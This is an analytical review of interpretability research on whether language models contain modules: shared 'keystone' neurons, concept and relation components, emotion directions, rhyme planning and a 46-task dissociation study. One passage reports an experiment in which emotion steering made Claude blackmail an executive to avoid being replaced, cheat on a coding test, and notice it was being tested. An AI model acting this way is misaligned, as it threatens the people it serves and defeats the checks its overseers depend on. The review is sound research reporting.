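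Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, offer a likely explanation for such collapses: a few units are essential to everything the model does. They gave models four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. For each prompt, they listed the most active units in each part of each layer, then kept only the units on all four lists. They count each output of the attention and feed-forward matrices as a neuron, including the feed-forward outputs that Liu and colleagues studied.

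Ji and colleagues call the most active of these shared units "keystone neurons". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90, or 0.0072% of the total. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 71.3% to 0%, and it also scored 0% on tests of mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. Removing the same number of random units lowered the knowledge score only to 70.6%. Replacing the keystone neurons' activations with their averages also gave 0% on every test, so the loss of accuracy was not just due to zero being an unnatural value.

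Ji and colleagues identified these units using four prompts. When they repeated the search with five separate sets of prompts, 80% to 95% of the selected units in most models were the same from one set to the next. Their description of the effect, that a model "loses all capabilities", does not fit every model. Without its keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B also scored 0% on all four tests, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it could still predict text fairly well.

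Keystone neurons make groups found by clustering harder to test, though they don't count against modules, since a model could have both a shared core and specialised groups. Yu and colleagues assign every neuron to a single module, even a neuron that all tasks use. They also rescale each neuron's activity by its own variation. Keystone neurons are strongly active but vary little, so the algorithm would place them according to small fluctuations. If one landed in a writing module, removing that module would ruin the model's stories along with everything else it does. A researcher who tested only stories would mistake the module for a group that specialises in writing.

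### Components for countries and relations

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed groups of autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and checked what else this damaged. They used questions that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city". The questions covered three facts about each of 10 countries, translations of 11 English words into three languages, and five ways of changing 8 verbs, such as forming the past tense.

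To find the groups, Deng and colleagues ran a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three solved examples. At each layer they kept the five most active features on every token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. Then they discarded features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The features that remained connected formed "components" running through several layers.

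A prompt has few tokens, and most of these features are active on very few of them. Two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1, whatever they represent. A component may therefore begin as the set of features active on one word, and experiments are needed to determine whether those features belong together.

For each prompt, removing two or three of the components changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than removing the others. Before the removal, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. Without the China component, its most likely answers were other countries' capitals, Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). Without the component for capitals, it gave no clear answer, and "the", "China" and "Beijing" each had a probability of 12% or less.

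Deng and colleagues then tried to produce predictable wrong answers by removing one component and amplifying another, using questions worded differently from the prompts they had taken the components from. When they removed the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model answered a question about China's language with "English", an official language of Nigeria. When they changed both the country, from China to Nigeria, and the relation, from currency to capital, the model answered a question about China's currency with "Abuja". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

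| Questions | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are good evidence that the model combines separate representations of a country and a relation. If it stored "the capital of Nigeria" only as one fact, it would be hard to produce the right answer by amplifying two components taken from different prompts. The method largely failed for verbs, and steering towards synonyms or antonyms never worked when the researchers changed only the relation. Deng and colleagues suggest that these relations depend too much on context to be handled by a component that simply promotes certain words, and that attention heads may handle them instead.

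Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiment with only the single most influential feature for each concept and relation. Success fell from 96%, 93% and 90% to 83%, 83% and 75%. They conclude that the model spreads concepts over groups of features. But changing one feature still succeeded at least 75% of the time, and changing many features is a larger intervention than changing one. A comparison with equally large groups of other influential features would show how much the grouping itself contributes.

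The removal tests were also fairly selective. Removing components for country facts left accuracy at 100% for other country questions and for verbs, and lowered it to 93% for translation. Removing translation components left accuracy at 100% for country facts and verbs, but lowered it to 83% for other translations. Removing verb components was much less selective, cutting accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three kinds of question. Discarding the frequently active features probably helped make the country and translation removals selective. In early experiments, removing those features made the model's output incoherent, much as removing keystone neurons does.

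The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose by hand which components stood for each concept and relation, and adjusted the procedure for each kind of question to get the best results. They could not rely on automatic descriptions of the features, since none of the descriptions for the Spain components mentioned Spain. Most of the results come from one small model, though they also tested country facts in a 9-billion-parameter version.

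Deng and colleagues call their components "semantic modules", but a China component represents one concept and could take part in any task involving China. Such a component is evidence for the claim about representation, that a concept can be spread over several features. The relation components are closer to functional modules, because the component for capitals works with many countries, though each covers only one kind of question. Neither kind of component is on the scale of a module for writing or mathematics.

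## Emotional and literary content, 2023 to 2026

Yu and colleagues did not report removing their creative writing module, so it is unclear whether the model needs it to write stories. Researchers studying emotion have gone further by changing the parts they found and measuring the effect on the output.

A model might recognise an emotion in a text, express one in a text it writes, or have one itself. Recognising and expressing an emotion are different abilities, since a model can label a message as furious and still answer it calmly. Neither ability shows whether a model could have an emotion. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 was involved in both recognition and expression, but it distinguished only positive from negative sentiment.

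### Inferring an emotion from an event

*Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023) reported that a language model represents 14 attributes of human emotion concepts in distinct groups of neurons. When the researchers manipulated these neurons, the model became worse at inferring emotions in new situations. The size of the decline depended partly on how important each attribute is to people's understanding of emotion.

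Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied where in a model emotions are inferred. They tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 6,800 short descriptions of events, each labelled with the emotion its writer reported feeling. The writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" reported pride, and the writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" reported fear. The models chose among 13 labels and agreed with the writer in at least about 40% of cases, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. Tak and colleagues analysed only the cases that a model got right.

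Tak and colleagues used activation patching at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. If a model given the text about the cobbler answers "fear" after receiving activations from the text about the knife, those activations carried the emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching worked best with the attention outputs of layers 9 to 11. Zeroing the outputs of the same layers lowered accuracy most, while zeroing the attention outputs of later layers had little effect. The other models showed a similar pattern around their own middle layers. The researchers conclude that attention heads in these middle layers collect emotional information from the text and bring it to the last token.

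To check whether these layers matter specifically for emotion, Tak and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B prompts in the same format that asked for the first word of the text. Patching worked best near the final layers for this task, so the model does not use the middle layers in the same way for every question in this format. But the first word does not depend on what the text means. To answer a question about where the event took place, the model would have to collect information from the description, as it does for emotion, and it might use layers 9 to 11 to do so. Tak and colleagues also did not test the first-word task with those layers zeroed, so their control does not show that zeroing them spares other tasks.

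They found directions for "appraisals" as well. According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions arise from judgments about a situation, such as how pleasant it is or how far someone else is responsible for it ("other-agency"). Tak and colleagues fitted a direction v for each appraisal that predicts the writers' ratings from the model's activations. They then removed the part of v that overlaps with the other appraisals' directions and added the remainder z to the running vector x:

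new x = x + β z / ‖z‖.

Suppose the direction for pleasantness is (3, 4) and the one for other-agency is (1, 0). Removing the first direction's overlap with the second leaves (0, 4). Adding a positive multiple of this vector raises the reading for pleasantness but leaves the reading for other-agency unchanged.

Raising other-agency at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made "guilt" more frequent. Raising pleasantness while lowering other-agency led to more "pride" answers and no "joy" answers. The same changes produced results that did not fit the theory in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The model's choice of label therefore depends on these directions at a particular depth. Tak and colleagues consider it essential to check whether such steering disrupts other language abilities.

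A model could also do well on such texts just by detecting emotional vocabulary. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objects that earlier studies used texts with phrases such as "I was devastated", though some of their texts, such as those about the cobbler and the knife, had no such phrases. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 scenes covering eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation, without using words for feelings. One scene shows a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photograph and an urn. He compared the scenes with 96 neutral texts on the same topics.

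In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, linear classifiers separated the emotional scenes from the neutral texts perfectly. They distinguished the eight emotions slightly less well in these scenes than in texts with emotion words. Keeman's score, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks matching texts above non-matching ones, was 4.6% to 6.7% lower for the smallest models and 1.1% to 1.9% lower for the larger ones. The models therefore represent emotions even when no word in the text names them.

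Keeman also concludes that detecting emotional content and naming the emotion rely on separate mechanisms. The difference in scores is weak evidence for this, because choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among eight, and one mechanism could produce both scores. Better evidence comes from a patching experiment, in which activations from texts with emotion words helped the models name the emotion in his scenes, whichever emotion those texts expressed. That would make sense if the activations carried a general signal that a text is emotional. But the result does not show that a model could lose one ability and keep the other.

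### Expressing an emotion

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the emotion in what a model writes, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 160 everyday situations, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, described without words for feelings. They instructed the model to reply to each of the 480 resulting texts in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. For each text, they averaged the model's activations under the six instructions and subtracted this average from each of the six, which cancels whatever depends on the situation. They then averaged the differences for each emotion over all the texts to get a direction for that emotion.

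Adding a direction to layers 11 to 20 produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of replies to new texts, without any instruction about emotion. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand.

To find the neurons behind a direction d, Wang and colleagues used the fact that each neuron adds aᵢ vᵢ to the running vector. Its contribution to the emotion is therefore

contribution = aᵢ (vᵢ · d).

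A neuron with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 contributes 0.6. When the researchers zeroed the two to four neurons per layer with the largest contributions, the running vector moved sharply away from the emotion direction. Zeroing up to 128 per layer had little additional effect, and zeroing random neurons had almost none.

Wang and colleagues take this as proof that a few neurons are necessary for emotion, but the test is partly circular. They chose the neurons for how far they push the running vector along d, and then measured how far the vector lies along d. Zeroing a neuron that contributes 0.6 therefore removes exactly 0.6 in its own layer. This measurement does not show whether the replies also become less emotional.

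Their evidence that these parts can produce an emotion is stronger. For each emotion, they assembled a circuit of 560 neurons and attention heads, ten times the number of attention and feed-forward layers in the model. They then shifted each unit's activation by the average difference between that emotion and the others. Without any instruction to express an emotion, 99.65% of the replies expressed the intended one. For surprise, the rate was 100%, compared with 67.71% for steering along a direction.

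The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many heads (0.454), so the neurons seem to form a separate small group for each emotion. The shared heads might handle emotion in general, or they might carry any instruction about how to reply, such as to be formal or to write in French. Wang and colleagues do not report testing the changed model on other tasks.

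Directions also controlled some models better than others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering succeeded in more than 92% of cases for happiness and surprise but in fewer than 5% for the four negative emotions, although the model expressed those emotions when instructed to. Wang and colleagues suspect that its safety training prevents negative steering.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character feels that emotion. To find one direction per emotion, they averaged the running vector over each emotion's stories, skipping the first 49 tokens, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which this vector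 varied most in neutral text, because these might have added noise.

These directions respond to more than vocabulary. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg in a message from someone who has taken Tylenol and whose pain is gone, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in later layers. The 171 directions also have a structure similar to the one psychologists find in people. The main axis of variation tracks how pleasant an emotion is (a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings), and the second tracks its intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because even a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure.

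The directions also affect what the model chooses. The researchers asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Without steering, the ratings ranged at least from 583, for helping to defraud elderly people, to 2,465, for being trusted with something important.

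Two further tests gave Claude an opportunity to misbehave. In one, it played a company's AI assistant and learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, it had to write code that summed a list faster than is normally possible, and it could cheat with a shortcut that worked only on the kind of list used to check the code. The researchers added or subtracted a direction, scaled to 5% of the running vector's usual length.

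| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects do not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced it, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat.

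When the researchers steered the model towards "desperate", it cheated on a programming problem without any clear sign of emotion in its text. This suggests that emotion directions influence tasks that are not about emotion, which bears on whether these directions form a module. The steering changed whether the model cheated, not how well it could program, so the result is not evidence of damage to coding ability. Sofroniew and colleagues add that the same method could find directions for many other concepts and that emotions have no special status in this respect.

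They say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that these internal representations produce patterns of behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that it feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in Claude. The directions mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current phrase, and the model uses the same ones whether the speaker is the user, Claude or a character in a story. A second set of directions, nearly at right angles to the first, represents the emotions of the other speaker.

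In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that this amounts to having emotions. In people, the brain activity that goes with an emotion varies, whereas the directions in Claude are consistent. Human emotions also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the directions in Claude change the output without this reorganisation.

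### Removing neurons for emotions and figures of speech

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied three models that take speech as input. Switching off the neurons for one emotion mostly harmed recognition of that emotion and largely spared the others. Like the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found, these neurons divide up one kind of task. This is evidence for separate groups of neurons within emotion recognition, but it does not show whether emotion as a whole is separate from grammar or arithmetic.

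In text models, removing emotion neurons has given less consistent results. Wang and colleagues describe the effects reported by Lee and colleagues (2025) as inconsistent or trivial. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, also got inconsistent results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for feed-forward neurons for six emotions and for metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm, and tested how well the model could recognise each. Setting the neurons to zero improved accuracy for eight of the ten categories. Some of the changes in accuracy are listed below.

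| Category | Neurons set to zero | Neurons set to the mean of the others | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46% | +6.79% | −9.25% |
| Sadness | +4.32% | −1.13% | −8.63% |
| Surprise | −2.85% | −3.59% | −11.42% |
| Metaphor | +3.37% | +5.62% | −7.29% |
| Humour | +10.67% | +7.23% | −4.28% |
| Sarcasm | −4.17% | −5.78% | −10.61% |

Zheng and colleagues suspect that other parts of the model take over when they remove a neuron completely. But the neurons may also have been the wrong ones. To select them, the researchers calculated for each neuron

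H = −Σ P log P,

where P is the share of tokens on which the neuron is active, for each emotion in turn. They kept the 1% with the lowest H, intending to find neurons that respond mainly to one emotion. This works if the values of P for a neuron add up to 1, but in the formula as printed they need not. A neuron that is active on 50% of tokens in happy text and 1% in the other five kinds has an H of about 0.58. A neuron that is active on only 0.1% of tokens in all six kinds has an H of about 0.04, so the formula prefers it although it is not selective at all. Removing such neurons would tell researchers little about emotion.

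The adaptive method uses different neurons, the 10% whose average activation differs most between, for example, happy and other sentences, and weakens them instead of switching them off. If accuracy on a separate set of examples does not fall, the program makes the masking stronger and repeats the test. Accuracy fell for all ten categories, but the procedure searches for settings that lower accuracy and might find some for any large set of neurons. To rule that out, the researchers would have to tune the masking of randomly chosen neurons in the same way and show that it lowers accuracy less.

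The evidence for emotion directions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an emotion module. Models represent emotions as directions that generalise across situations, and in the models where steering works, changing these directions reliably changes labels, replies and decisions. There is also some evidence for small groups of neurons that serve single emotions. But none of these results shows a double dissociation between emotion and another ability, such as arithmetic or answering factual questions about the same stories. A test might well not find one, as happened when Jamaa and colleagues tried to separate social reasoning from arithmetic. Inferring what someone feels may also be one case of reasoning about other people, not a separate ability.

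### Planning a rhyme

Rhyme is one of the clearest things to test in literary writing, because the model has to prepare for a word several tokens away. Suppose a couplet begins "The harbour lamps went out that night". If the model has already selected "light" to end the second line, it can produce words that lead up to it. Otherwise, it may reach the end of the line with no rhyme that makes sense.

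A qualitative study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had suggested that the model plans in this way. The study used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, proposed simpler methods and applied them to many models. They could steer a model towards a different rhyme, such as one ending in "-ight". The same approach worked for answers to questions, such as "whale". Preparing for a later word is also useful outside poetry. To choose between "a" and "an", for instance, a model needs some information about the noun to come. The steering results are therefore evidence of planning, but they do not show that part of the model is reserved for verse.

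In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families in more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear classifier could predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the activations at the line break, and it did so more accurately in larger models. Activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

This result does not necessarily contradict the steering result, since steering can push activations beyond their normal range. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the finding concerns one kind of information at one point in a poem. A representation of the ending "-ight" may also help with spelling or listing words that sound alike. If so, removing it would also worsen performance on those tasks, and the representation would be one of sound rather than part of a literary module.

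Rhyme and figures of speech are only a small part of literature, so experiments on them cannot show whether a model has separate groups of neurons for plot, genre or an author's style. To show that such a group exists, researchers would have to remove it and find, for example, that the model can no longer follow a story's plot but can still follow an equally long legal argument. The results on characters' feelings are some evidence against a separate module for fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion directions from short stories, and the same directions were active in ordinary conversations and influenced Claude's decisions about code.

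## Language, formal, social and physical reasoning: the 46-task study of August 2026

In August 2026, Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a double dissociation for much broader abilities than emotion and rhyme, neither of which researchers have doubly dissociated from another ability. They compared language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world, because neuroscientists have linked each of these to a separate network in the human brain.

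Some of the evidence for these brain networks comes from people with brain damage. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) describes research led by Evelina Fedorenko, who also took part in the 46-task study. Two people whose strokes had left them with severe difficulty understanding and producing language had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as reversing the digits, and choose the missing piece of a geometric pattern. They did as well as a control group and could convey the rules with gestures or a sketch. However, a language model learns to reason from text, so it might not keep logic and language separate.

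### Forty-six tasks in four domains

| Domain | Tasks | Human brain network | Example of a change that alters the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Language network | "know these" becomes "know this" (men → man) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Multiple demand network | 132 − 129 becomes 130 − 129 (3 → 1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Intuitive physics network | A rubber duck in water becomes an iron chain (floats → sinks) |
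| Social reasoning | 9 | Theory of mind network | Someone wins a competition or loses it (joyful → sad) |

Each task consists of 204 to 2,664 pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. In a physical task about light, the prompt first gives two solved examples, in which wet peat moss absorbs sunlight and a window pane reflects the light of a lamp. It then describes a flashlight pointed at "a piece of rough charcoal on the table", and the right answer is "absorbs". In the other version, the flashlight points at "the shiny steel blade of a kitchen knife", and the right answer is "reflects". One of the social tasks gives the model the sentence "Ali lauded Wei in front of the class", and the model has to identify how Wei feels. The right answer is "proud", or "ashamed" when "shamed" replaces "lauded".

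Han and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They included a task for a model only if the model answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. They then used attribution patching to score every feed-forward neuron and kept the top 0.1% for each task, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

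The scores cover only the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. A neuron that represents charcoal as dark when the model processes the word "charcoal" will not be on the list if other parts of the model carry this information to the end of the prompt. Attribution patching also misses neurons that have the same value on both versions of a prompt. In one physical task, the question changes from which of two objects is easier to stack to which is harder, so a neuron that represents how well bricks stack may have the same value on both and be left off the list.

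### How many neurons the tasks share

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Hanna and colleagues had used the same measure for connections.

The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These are raw values; the researchers rescaled the overlaps only to draw a diagram. Two lists of 1,000 neurons with 229 in common have an overlap of 229 / 1,771 = 12.9%, so two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%.

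Two random lists would share about 0.1% of their neurons, so even tasks in different domains share far more top neurons than expected by chance. But tasks in the same domain still differ considerably. For a typical pair, of the top neurons on their two lists, more than three quarters appear on only one.

In all six models, tasks from the same domain overlapped more than tasks from different domains. Average overlap ranged from 11.1% to 14.2% within domains and from 2.3% to 3.5% across domains. The ranking of task pairs by overlap was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

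Han and colleagues then had an algorithm group the tasks by overlap, without using their domain labels. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of tasks that are together in both groupings or apart in both, and corrects for chance. The index is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. It was 0.78 here, so the algorithm recovered most of the division. But the researchers had set the number of groups to four, so the clustering shows that a division into four is similar to the one from brain research, not that four is the right number.

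### What ablation did

Han and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons affect the answers by changing the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, they could run the model on the flashlight and the charcoal, but give the top neurons for the floating and sinking task the values they have when the model reads about the knife blade. All other neurons would respond to the charcoal as usual. If the model then answered "reflects", the neurons selected for floating would also carry information about light.

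The researchers did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. The table shows the averages over the six models. The last two columns show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
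| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The overall loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning. Its 20 tasks form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, out of 580 pairs within domains. Language supplies 56, and physical and social reasoning 72 each. The average over all pairs is therefore

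(380 × 32.0 + 56 × 20.4 + 72 × 16.0 + 72 × 7.9) / 580 = 25.9.

If each domain counts equally, the average loss is (32.0 + 20.4 + 16.0 + 7.9) / 4 = 19.1 points. Without the formal tasks, the average pair loses 14.3 points. The gap between 19.1 and 2.5 is still large, but the overall figure alone makes the physical and social results look stronger than they are.

The evidence is strongest for language. Changing the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, and changing the other domains' neurons lowered language scores by 0.4 points on average. The earlier localiser experiments left open the possibility that a model without its "language units" failed at everything. This double dissociation answers that doubt, because the models still reasoned about as well after their language neurons were changed.

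The social result is much weaker. Scores on social tasks fell 7.9 points when the researchers changed neurons from other social tasks, and 3.7 points when they changed neurons from other domains. Neither comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.074 for the effect of social neurons on other tasks, and p = 0.146 for the effect of other neurons on social tasks). The "other domains" figures combine three domains, so they could hide a closer link between two domains, such as social and physical reasoning.

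Giving neurons the values they take on a problem with a different answer both removes information and adds misleading information. Han and colleagues note that this drives the model towards the wrong answer. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two neutral replacements. The table shows the loss on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Values from the altered problem | Average values | Zero |
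|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With neutral values, the average loss within the four domains falls from about 18 points to about 5. The loss on other domains is only 0.6 or 0.7 points, whichever domain's neurons the researchers replace, so the loss is still larger within a domain than outside it. This difference was statistically significant in all comparisons with neutral values, including the social ones. But a model whose top neurons for one physical task are fixed at their average values loses only 1.8 points on other physical tasks, so it can hardly be said to depend on them. Either other neurons compensate, or the relevant information passes through many more neurons than the top 0.1%.

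### Larger groups of neurons

Han and colleagues also tried lists of other sizes. The overlaps below are averages over the six models. The losses are for Qwen2.5-32B with misleading values, and each domain counts equally.

| Neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
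| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains at every list size, so the difference doesn't depend on one particular threshold. But it gets much smaller as the lists grow. With the top 5% of neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 25% of their neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 19%. Chance explains some of this overlap, since longer lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists of this size would have a Jaccard overlap of only 2.6%.

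So the specialisation is concentrated in a small number of the most influential neurons. A much larger group contributes less per neuron and serves several domains. The word "module" suggests a part with a clear boundary, but in these figures specialisation seems to decline gradually from the most influential neurons to the rest.

Han and colleagues give one example of how a larger ablation affects a model's writing. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and set the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time to zero. With the language neurons zeroed, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Zeroing the physical neurons instead led to wrong conclusions in sound grammar. The example covers only one question and one model.

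### Shared computation or shared subject matter

Two physical tasks might share neurons because the model reasons about both in the same way, or because both contain words such as "glass" and "water". Han and colleagues used two controls to tell these explanations apart.

In the first, they ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio dropped to 1.6 (p = 0.05). GPT-2 therefore separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but hardly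 separated those three from one another.

Han and colleagues conclude that the modules depend on a model being able to do the tasks, and are not a product of the texts or the method. The second claim is well supported, because if the wording of the prompts were enough to produce the four groups in any transformer, they should have appeared in GPT-2. The first is less certain, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in much more than its ability to reason. It is 200 to 1,000 times smaller and probably has a cruder representation of materials and feelings. Attribution patching, which looks for neurons that make the answers to the two versions differ, also has little to detect in a model that gives the same answer to both.

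For the second control, the researchers measured how similar the prompts of any two tasks are, in four ways. One compares the words they contain (TF-IDF). Two average a fixed vector for each word or token, taken either from an older word list called GloVe or from the input layer of Qwen2.5-32B. The fourth, SBERT, is a small transformer that turns a whole sentence into a vector, so it can take account of how the words combine. They sorted the tasks by each measure, as they had done with the neurons. They also fitted the equation

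neuron overlap = β × same domain + γ × similarity of prompts + constant,

where "same domain" is 1 or 0. If similar wording explained the whole effect, β would be about zero.

| Basis of the grouping | Agreement with the four domains | β after allowing for this similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

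None of the measures recovers the domains as well as the neurons do, and β is significantly above zero in every case, so vocabulary alone does not explain the result. But β is much smaller with SBERT than with the other three, which suggests that similar meaning accounts for part of the domain effect seen with the cruder measures. A better measure of meaning might reduce β further. The large models represent meaning far better than SBERT does, but the researchers compared only their input vectors, before any layer has processed the text.

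The format of the prompts may also matter. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Neurons that help the model match a new case to one of two labels could be useful in all seven, whatever the labels mean. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples. Physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains, as one would expect if some of its neurons handle the format, but the overlap could have other causes.

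Formal reasoning tasks share possible answers. A neuron that raises the score of "3" over other numbers is useful whenever the answer might be 3, whether the task is to subtract, sort a list or follow code. The researchers' control measured the similarity of prompts, so it does not account for shared answers. Csordás and colleagues had found in 2020 that whether two tasks shared weights in small networks depended more on the position of the inputs and outputs than on the operation. Shared answers cannot explain the physical result, however, because most physical tasks have their own pair of labels, such as "floats" and "sinks" or "breaks" and "bounces".

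Some results favour shared computation. Arithmetic in symbols and arithmetic in words use the same neurons, although the prompts look nothing alike. Many language tasks are about people, as in "Katherine can't help herself", but language shares few neurons with social reasoning or anything else. The language result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the altered prompts change only a grammatical cue such as gender or number, so attribution patching misses neurons that respond to people in general.

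The controls so far show that the four groups of neurons are not just a product of shared words, but they do not show whether each group is tied to a kind of reasoning or to a subject. An experiment that varied subject matter and computation separately would settle this. For example, "Five bricks fall into a lake and two are pulled out. How many are left?" is about physical objects but requires subtraction, while "Do the bricks float?" is about the same objects but requires physical reasoning. If the neurons for physical tasks affected only the second answer, they would be tied to physical reasoning, whereas an effect on both answers would tie them to physical objects.

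### Other evidence on physical and social reasoning

No independent team appears to have repeated the 46-task experiment as of October 2026. Earlier experiments with localisers gave less consistent results. AlKhamissi and colleagues found networks for reasoning and social tasks in only some models, and a larger follow-up by Jamaa and colleagues failed to find them. The 46-task study looked at hidden feed-forward neurons instead of layer outputs, and chose them for their effect on the answer instead of their response to a type of text. Either difference could explain why it succeeded. Social reasoning was also the weakest domain in the 46-task study, so its results are closer to the earlier ones than the main findings suggest.

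*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) compares theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Ablation gave "suggestive evidence" that the two share mechanisms in language models. According to the paper, they probably share general abilities as well as social reasoning. If pragmatic reasoning does belong with theory of mind, separating language from social reasoning divides what most people would call understanding language. The eight language tasks avoid this problem because they test only grammar, word forms and categories of words.

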